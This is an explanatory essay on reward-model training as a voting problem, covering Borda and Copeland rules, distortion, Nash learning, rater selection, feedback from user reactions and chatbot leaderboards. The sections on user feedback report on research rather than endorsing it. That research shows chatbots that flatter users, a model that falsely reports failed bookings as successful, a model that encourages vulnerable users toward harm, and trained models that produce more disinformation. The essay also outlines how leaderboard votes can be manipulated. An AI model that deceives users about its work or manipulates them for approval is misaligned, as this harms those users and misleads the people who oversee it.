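The winner can also depend on a step that looks like routine data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers before fitting the model. The scores then rank answers by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Answer a wins both of its contests, so it would come first, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed.

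### A paraphrase can change the winner

Without c, a beats b by 60 to 40. If c is a slightly worse paraphrase of b, adding it gives b a rival that it always beats, while a gets one that it beats only 60 percent of the time. Nobody has changed their mind about a or b, but b now wins, because the paraphrase helped it instead of splitting its vote.

b overtakes a only if more than 80 percent of the raters prefer b to its paraphrase, c. But clones can shift the scores even when raters see no difference between them, because every other answer's average then counts its contest with b twice. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard method is sensitive to near-duplicates. These are common because language models write many of the candidate answers and tend to give the same answer in different words.

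Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. A group of paraphrases then shares roughly the weight that one of them would have alone. In a test with a single prompt, where language models both wrote and rated the answers, adding paraphrases changed the standard scores considerably more than the weighted ones.

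Someone still has to decide how to measure the distance between two answers. The guarantee also assumes that raters who can hardly tell two answers apart choose between them almost at random. If b and c each had half of a's weight, then to win, b would need more than 90 percent of raters to prefer it to c, instead of 80 percent. All raters in the example prefer b to c, so b would still win.

### Is b the wrong winner?

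The 60 percent who prefer a can reasonably complain that b won, but the other 40 percent could complain if a won, because they rank it last. Everyone ranks b first or second. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, and many people seem to want that from a collective choice. Most of the subjects in Ambuehl and Bernheim's experiment behaved as if they added up points for each rank, so they would probably have picked b too.

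Whether b deserves to win depends on what c is. If c is a truly different answer, the minority's ranking c above a suggests that they strongly dislike a. If c is a paraphrase of b, we learn almost nothing new from its position. The comparisons are identical either way, so a method that uses only comparisons has to treat both cases alike.

Broad acceptability also has a drawback. Halpern and colleagues relay an old criticism that the Borda rule can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A chatbot that learned in this way might write tolerable but unmemorable poems for everyone.

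Siththaranjan and colleagues add that raters can gain by misreporting what they want. If 20 percent of all raters (a third of a's supporters) pretended to prefer c to b, b's score would fall from 0.7 to 0.6, tying with a. If a few more did the same, a would win. Hired raters seldom have much at stake and may not know which other answers are being considered, but an organised group that volunteered as raters would have more reason to try.

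### Votes on different questions

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the rater is and what instructions they were given. They studied a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both.

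They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The model trained only on judgements of helpfulness did so for 52 percent of the prompts, and the model trained only on judgements of harmlessness did so for 4 percent. The combined model, which added up both kinds of judgement as if they were votes on a single question, did so for 25 percent.

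Their remedy has the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when raters disagree, and judges the answer by the bottom of that range. One version cut the rate from 32 to 13 percent without making the model worse at recognising helpful answers. The remedy amounts to a new voting rule, under which strong objections from some raters count for more than approval from the rest.

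### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose that including the information makes each of 80 well-off users one unit worse off and each of 20 poorer users 50 units better off. Including it would produce a net gain of 920 units (1,000 − 80), but it loses the comparison by 80 to 20.

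Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers by their average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Gölz and colleagues calculated how much this can reduce the benefit to people. In their model, each answer has a value between 0 and 1 for each person. Someone who values two answers at $u$ and $u'$ picks the first with probability $\sigma(\eta(u-u'))$, where $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose what they value more. The data therefore contain some information about strength of preference, because people with a weak preference choose less consistently. But differences between strong preferences barely show, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100 percent of the time.

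For example, suppose $\eta$ is 5. Twenty percent of people value answer $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0, while the other 80 percent value $b$ at 0.1 and $a$ at 0. The first group picks $a$ 99 percent of the time and the second picks $b$ 62 percent of the time, so each answer wins about half of the comparisons overall. The two look equally good, even though the average value of $a$ is 0.2 and that of $b$ is 0.08. If there are many other answers like $b$, a method that treats every pair as tied will almost never pick $a$.

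The distortion of a method is the average value of the best possible choice divided by the average value of the method's own choice, in the worst case. With one comparison per person, Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many answers. For $\eta = 5$ this is about 2.5, as in the example. The Borda rule has a higher distortion than $D$, but never more than $D^2$, or about 6.4.

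The penalty for drifting from the original model can make RLHF much worse, because the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\eta$. This can happen if the raters mostly compared answers with one that the original model hardly ever gives. The scores then fit those comparisons at the expense of comparisons between the answers the model can realistically choose from. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when raters see the same mix of answers that the original model gives. All these figures are worst cases, so a typical system may lose far less.

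Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots, also fits Bradley–Terry scores, so the same mathematics applies. The top-ranked chatbot may therefore not be the one that benefits users most on average.

Asking raters for slightly more information could help a great deal. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater can reveal the whole mix of preferences in a population, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, but one comparison can't. How long people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

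### When every rater agrees and the model doesn't

The Borda rule satisfies unanimity, so if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets a higher score. But this guarantee depends on the reward model being able to give each answer any score. Real reward models calculate scores from an answer's features, so changing one answer's score also changes others. A linear reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater.

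Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, using an example with only one rater. In the version below, each answer has two features, detail and clarity. The rater gives detail a weight of 0.5 and clarity a weight of 1. The squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1, and the best fit is close to 1 for detail and 0.05 for clarity.

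| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Value to the rater | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers c to b, but the model ranks b higher. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the other answers mainly in detail. The model fits those two better by putting nearly all its weight on detail, and the penalty for misranking b and c is small because they hardly differ. Ordinary training needn't limit the weights in this way, but disagreement between raters can have a similar effect, because large score differences then conflict with some raters' choices.

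Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, including those that score answers with a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. The failures require carefully placed answers, and the construction for polynomials uses 8 of them at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10. These proofs therefore don't show that large reward models often rank answers against raters' unanimous preferences.

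Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, a version of Copeland that must respect unanimity. They had to add that requirement separately because, as they prove, no linear rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair can guarantee unanimity. Their rule searches among possible rankings, so it doesn't fit easily into ordinary training, which minimises a loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training but change the data. They show that a linear reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers evenly and all the differences have the same size. Even coverage isn't enough if the sizes vary. A company could rescale the differences to the same size, but perfectly even coverage is an idealisation.

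Even with such data, the model may go against the majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If two groups disagree, strict majority rule requires the model to switch completely from one group's view to the other's when the second group's share passes 50 percent, and a compromise may be better. They also apply their results mainly to training in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. Unanimity matters more there than with hundreds of human raters, who will rarely all agree.

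### Letting answers compete directly

Some patterns of preference don't fit any set of scores. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds win requires a score gap of about 0.69. So a would have to score 0.69 above b, b 0.69 above c, and c 0.69 above a, which is impossible.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this example to show that richer features can make a reward model fit worse. With few features, a model can't tell some answers apart, so it misses real preferences between them. More features let it distinguish those answers but also expose more preference cycles, which no scores can fit. In the paper's tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate number of features often worked best.

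*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes doing without a single score. The company fits a model that predicts, for any two answers, how likely people are to prefer one to the other. It then treats training as a game between two versions of the chatbot, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, and looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that people prefer an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing. No other version of the chatbot can beat $\pi^*$ more than half the time.

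Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that this method follows a voting rule called maximal lotteries. The rule may choose the winner by chance, and it sets the probabilities so that no other lottery would beat the chosen one on average in majority comparisons. In the cycle, each answer gets a probability of one third, because extra weight on any of them would give an advantage to the answer that beats it. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets a probability of 1, so in the example with 60 and 40 percent, answer a wins whether or not c is present.

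*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that a cycle must exist when there is no Condorcet winner, and can exist even when there is one. A cycle of the second kind contains only answers that lose to the winner, so it doesn't affect maximal lotteries.

Nash learning also has the lowest distortion possible with one comparison per person. According to Gölz and colleagues, it reaches $D$ exactly, with or without the penalty for drifting. Exact copies of an answer don't affect it, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can.

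But Nash learning doesn't help the students who need the Pell Grant, because with only two options it follows the majority, as the Borda rule does. With more options, it can be harsher on a minority than Borda is. In the 60–40 example, it always chooses a, which 40 percent of raters rank last, over the compromise b. A company that switches from RLHF to Nash learning is therefore choosing majority rule over broad acceptability, which is a political choice as well as a technical one.

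### How comparisons and engagement fail differently

Asking people to compare options would correct the worst failure of engagement-weighted ranking, in which one angry reply put post B first even though all five users preferred post A. In a direct comparison, A would have won 5 to 0, and the angry user's dislike of B would have counted against it, as she intended.

Comparisons do worse when a minority cares much more than the majority. If six users mildly prefer A and four strongly prefer B, comparisons favour A by 6 to 4, even if the four have far more to gain. Comparisons usually show what people are for or against, but lose most of the information about how strongly they feel.

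Engagement-weighted feeds also tend to favour provocative posts, while training on comparisons tends to favour answers that few people mind. People who dislike a post without reacting to it don't lower its ranking in a feed, but under the Borda rule, an answer loses points for every rater who prefers another one.

In engagement-weighted ranking, the company influences the result by setting the weights for likes and replies. RLHF has no such weights, but the company still decides which answers to compare and how often to compare each pair, and either decision can change which answer wins.

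### Who are the raters?

A voting rule can only combine the preferences of the people who take part. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduces a reward model for AI-generated images, used an unusually young group of raters, 89 percent of whom were between 18 and 40. *HPSv3* presents this as an advantage because people in this group know current fashion trends. That is reasonable if the aim is to please fashion-conscious customers, but such a group can't represent the public.

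The mix of raters can decide which answer wins. Suppose everyone under 40 ranks three answers a, b, c, and everyone older ranks them b, c, a. If 89 percent of raters are under 40, a has a Borda score of 0.89 and b has 0.56, so a wins. If half are under 40, a has 0.5 and b has 0.75, so b wins. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters' demographics affect which chatbot behaviour they prefer, and that one average score can hide disagreements between groups. HUMAINE, the paper's project for comparing chatbots, recruits people from different demographic groups and adjusts the results to match census data.

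A representative sample is only part of what democratic authority requires. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters may have:

- Extension: raters apply the designers' own views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. The designers may overrule them freely.
- Evidence: raters help the designers find something out, such as whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive.
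- Authority: raters decide how the system should behave, because they represent the wider population. The designers then have a reason to follow their decision even if they think it is wrong.

How a company should treat disagreement depends on whom the raters represent. If they stand in for the designers, a rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake, and the company can reasonably check raters against answers the designers have already marked. If they represent the public, the same check would remove dissenting voters. Raters in the first role might be asked "Which best fits company policy?", and raters in the second might be asked "As a representative of the community, how would you weigh helpfulness against harmlessness?"

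Coyne recommends separating the judgements and choosing the right role for each. A company might ask doctors whether medical advice is accurate, a representative sample whether a joke is offensive, and its own trained staff whether an answer follows its rules. Only someone in the authority role does anything like voting, so a company can't call its training democratic just because thousands of people took part.

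Coyne thinks raters must be a random or representative sample of the population to have authority, and that the designers must probably consent to being bound by the raters. Designers seldom give that consent explicitly. Coyne compares a group that meets both conditions to a "mini-legislature" and cites philosophers who want to choose political representatives by lot.

This is a lower standard than Lazar's, which requires authorisation by the people subject to the power. Under Coyne's conditions, the company consents on its own behalf, and the public has no say in whether to hand the decision to a sample of raters. The company also writes the questions and picks the answers to compare, so the raters don't control the agenda. And it could withdraw its consent after a result it disliked, much as Facebook abolished its user votes in 2012. A parliament could fix some of these problems by requiring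 panels drawn by lot for certain questions, setting out how companies must select them, and making their decisions binding.

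## Does training AI on user reactions repeat the problems of engagement ranking?

Chatbots are shaped by their users as well as by paid raters. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, keep chatting or leave, and come back the next day or don't. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, by Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), lists these signals and compares them with the clicks and likes that train recommender systems. The paper argues that paid raters follow researchers' guidelines, so training on their choices may miss what ordinary users want.

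That is a fair objection to raters, and it resembles the case for trusting clicks over surveys. But reactions share many of the weaknesses of clicks.

| | Paid comparison | Thumbs-up or heart | More chatting, return visits | Leaderboard vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person see another answer? | Yes | Usually not | No | Yes |
| Does the person mean to judge the answer? | Yes | Often | Rarely | Yes |
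| Who takes part? | People the company hires | Users who choose to react | All users, but mostly heavy ones | Volunteers, who also choose the questions |

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot similar questions. Ninety-eight prefer a plain answer and never give hearts. The other two prefer a gushing answer and give it a heart half the time. The gushing answer therefore gets a heart 1 percent of the time, and the plain one never does. A reward model that predicts hearts will score the gushing answer higher, although 98 of the 100 people would choose the plain one in a direct comparison.

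### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot give a heart to about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million replies with and without them. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, which were scored by other reward models trained on paid raters' judgments. X's feed formula also puts weights on predicted reactions, though Meta applied each of its three rewards to a separate set of prompts.

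Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Training picked up the pattern. In one example, a high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was "It was nice chatting with you", followed by good wishes for the rest of the day. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

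The 28 percent increase is small in absolute terms, about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness scores came from a reward model, so they don't show that users found the replies 16 percent less useful. Han and colleagues also report that their heart predictor was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals.

The experiment gives some support to using reactions in moderation. With a weight of 0.1, the chatbot got more hearts, lost little helpfulness and didn't repeat its goodbyes. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week, though this may be because contented people do both. The effects depend on which reaction the company rewards. Rewarding hearts made the chatbot close conversations early, whereas rewarding longer conversations would probably make it prolong them.

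### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used a similar signal in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of users, and it didn't publish separate tests of each change. The thumbs data probably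 contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

The checks before release also relied on users' reactions. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they used ChatGPT. The results were good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. If people reward flattery, a model that training has made more flattering will do well in a trial that measures their approval.

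OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its fuller account, it promised to test for sycophancy and said that concerns about behaviour would block a release even when trials with users looked good. In effect, the company's staff can now overrule users' approval, which makes the process less like a vote. The precaution is sensible, though, because someone who enjoys one agreeable reply can't see how thousands of them affect people in distress.

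Sycophancy also remains a problem in Anthropic's Claude models. The company reported it in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. These figures don't show what caused it. Training on paid raters' choices may also contribute, according to earlier research cited in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). Asking people to compare answers carefully reduces the problems of quick reactions, but people can still prefer flattery after thinking about it.

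### Experiments on training for approval

Months before the GPT-4o episode, Williams and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error. During training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

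In another task, some users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. The other 98 percent would have had nothing to complain about, whereas a feed's heavy users affect what strangers see, so the strangers may notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often failed to detect the problem. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some tasks, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

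Vulnerable users were easy to identify in the simulation because the researchers included hints in the background descriptions that these people were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users seldom have such descriptions, but a chatbot that remembers months of conversation might hold similar clues.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effect of training AI models on votes from simulated audiences. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each message, and training made the models more likely to write the version the majority chose. The figures below come from a method in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Each figure is the percentage of messages that another AI model flagged as misleading.

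| Type of message | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The rates were low, and Llama's misleading posts became rarer. The best-known figure from the experiment, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. The abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Llama's gain also came with more disinformation and populism, but those increases were 26 and 8.5 percent, so the trade-off varies more than the abstract suggests.

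The simulated audience saw only the messages, not the product descriptions or news articles behind them, so it couldn't check claims and penalize false ones. An invented detail may also make a message more appealing. One sales pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Real people shared some of the simulated audience's tastes, preferring the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

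### Chatbot leaderboards as elections

Public leaderboards are closer to elections, because they combine votes into one ranking for everybody. Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), the best-known leaderboard, write a prompt, compare two answers, and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which prevents people from favouring a famous brand. Its Bradley–Terry scores make the ranking behave much like a Borda count.

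Developers care about the result because customers and investors do. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, and that developers could withdraw scores they didn't like. Keeping only the best score exaggerates a model's quality even if the variants are equally good. If each score has a random error of typically 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledged this.

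Arena replied that every developer could test variants privately. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the advantage would fade as new votes came in. It also objected that a simulated gain of more than 100 points rested on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. That objection seems fair, but Arena has an interest in the answer.

Arena and its critics disagreed less about how the data were divided than their exchange suggests. Arena said that open models had 40.9 percent, not the 8.8 percent it attributed to its critics. But that lower figure covered only fully open-source models. The critics put the share of proprietary developers at 61.4 percent, which leaves 38.6 percent for everyone else, close to Arena's figure.

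Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. But if a developer releases a model after testing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. It hasn't adopted the critics' main proposal, to publish every variant's score.

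Limiting private tests wouldn't stop developers from entering the same model several times in public. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that this can benefit a developer even if all voters are honest and agree about quality, because each copy gets its own random sample of votes and one may score high by chance. The models are also closely matched, with the top one beating the 20th only 58 percent of the time. The researchers propose having developers rank their own models. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores, so a copy that scored high by chance gains nothing.

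Dishonest voters can do more damage. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three methods on about 100,000 past votes covering 55 models:

- Casting up to 10,000 strategic votes lifted some models by as many as 20 places. When the favoured model wasn't in the pair, it usually helped to vote for the worse answer, since that hurt a stronger rival.
- Adding ten copies of a carefully chosen third model lifted one model from 19th place to 4th. The copies gave it easy wins that its rivals didn't get.
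- Writing prompts in a language that the favoured model handles well also raised its rank, without anyone having to vote dishonestly.

Together, the methods could lift a model by up to 45 places. Strategic voters need to know which models they are judging, but Fleisig and colleagues could identify open-weight models from their answers with more than 80 percent precision. The same attacks would take more effort on the live site because it has millions of votes. Even so, a few votes can matter when scores are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing three in every 100,000 votes could change the top of the ranking.

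Even with plenty of honest votes, a single ranking can serve many users badly. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) imagine six models, a to f, which 60 percent of users rank in alphabetical order and 40 percent in reverse. Arena's method puts a, b and c on top, the three models that the 40 percent like least. Haghtalab and colleagues propose that no model outside the top $k$ should be preferred by more than $1/k$ of users to every model in it. The limit for a top three is one third, and 40 percent of users prefer f to every other model, so the top three would have to include f.

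Haghtalab and colleagues describe a second population that would give exactly the same percentages in every comparison of two models, but in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c, so nobody puts f first. The overall percentages alone therefore can't show whether a leaderboard is shutting out 40 percent of its users or none. Finding out requires linking several votes by the same person, which is why their method collects a number of comparisons from each user.

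According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has since July 2026 also offered rankings based on votes predicted by reward models, which were trained on millions of users' choices. This saves time, but like a feed's forecasts, it replaces some people's judgements with predictions based on other people's.

### Asking people about the rules

A company can also ask people how its models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic did this with the Collective Intelligence Project. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a similar exercise. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, presented in *Science* in 2024, instead helps small groups find a statement on a political question that their members can accept.

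| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 Americans | About 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries | Several thousand people in the UK |
| How the organisers combined the input | Participants voted on proposed rules; researchers selected, grouped and rewrote them | Participants ranked answers; researchers and AI models turned disagreements with OpenAI's rules into proposals | A model predicted how each member would rank draft statements, and a voting rule picked one |
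| What changed | Anthropic trained a test model on the rules | OpenAI announced changes to some of its written rules | The group received a statement, which members could criticise and the system then revised |
| Who had the final say | The researchers | OpenAI | Group members judged the statement, but it bound nobody |

In Anthropic's project, people proposed the rules as well as voting on them, which gave them some control of the agenda. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says that the model trained on the public's rules did at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own. It also warns that the process is a kind of majority rule, which could leave minorities under principles they reject. A model also may not follow its written rules, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows each principle.

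OpenAI's participants had less control. They didn't read its rulebook, the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained the rankings. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 percent of the time. That figure may overstate support for the rules, because the AI model had learned from data about human preferences.

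The disagreements were mostly about politics, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It had a serious reason not to follow the rankings automatically. Someone judging one political message may find it harmless, but the company has to consider what happens if a campaign orders a million. However, OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it focused on preferences they shared and left their disagreements for later research.

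Some researchers keep a record of disagreements between raters. The PRISM dataset (2024) links ratings of AI answers by 1,500 people from 75 countries to information about each person. Researchers can use it to check whether disagreement about an answer is related to traits such as age or country. A company would still have to decide whose view its model should follow.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model give each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it. If 51 percent of raters prefer one answer and 49 percent another, standard training and Nash learning both produce a model that always gives the first, when neither includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. A proportional model would give the second about 49 percent of the time. The proposed method doesn't require data on which group each rater belongs to. It uses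 the raters' comparisons to infer which group sizes are possible, and guarantees that the model gives each group's favourite answer with a probability of at least some fraction of that group's share.

The guarantee can't be exact, because comparisons don't always reveal the groups. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two populations that produce identical comparisons, although f is the favourite of 40 percent of people in one and of nobody in the other. Proportional answering would also give a person from the majority the minority's answer nearly half the time, even though the chatbot could have asked what they wanted.

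### Personal taste and matters of fact

Companies can adapt a chatbot to each user, as they do with feeds, so the majority's preferences often don't have to override anyone else's. A chatbot can suit individual tastes in style better than a feed can, because it can write a short answer for one user and a long one for another, while a feed can only select from existing posts.

The same ability makes reactions more dangerous to train on. A human author can refuse to write bait and accept a smaller audience, but training changes the model until it produces whatever is rewarded. In the political task that Williams and colleagues designed, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with each user's opinions, however extreme. Every user approved of the answer they got, but the answers given to different users contradicted one another.

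Popularity is also a bad way to settle matters of fact. If 10 percent of raters wrongly believe that a vaccine causes a disease, a proportional chatbot would repeat the mistake in up to one in ten answers on the subject. A majority can be wrong as well. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) instead has the public state the aims and experts work out which rules would achieve them.

Many questions are harder to assign. Doctors can say how often a drug causes a side effect, but not how many warnings a patient wants to read. Whether a chatbot should help a campaign write targeted messages isn't only a matter for the user or for experts, because the messages affect people outside the conversation. Somebody therefore has to decide which questions go to users, which to experts and which to the public. OpenAI did much of this in its exercise by choosing the prompts before anyone ranked an answer.
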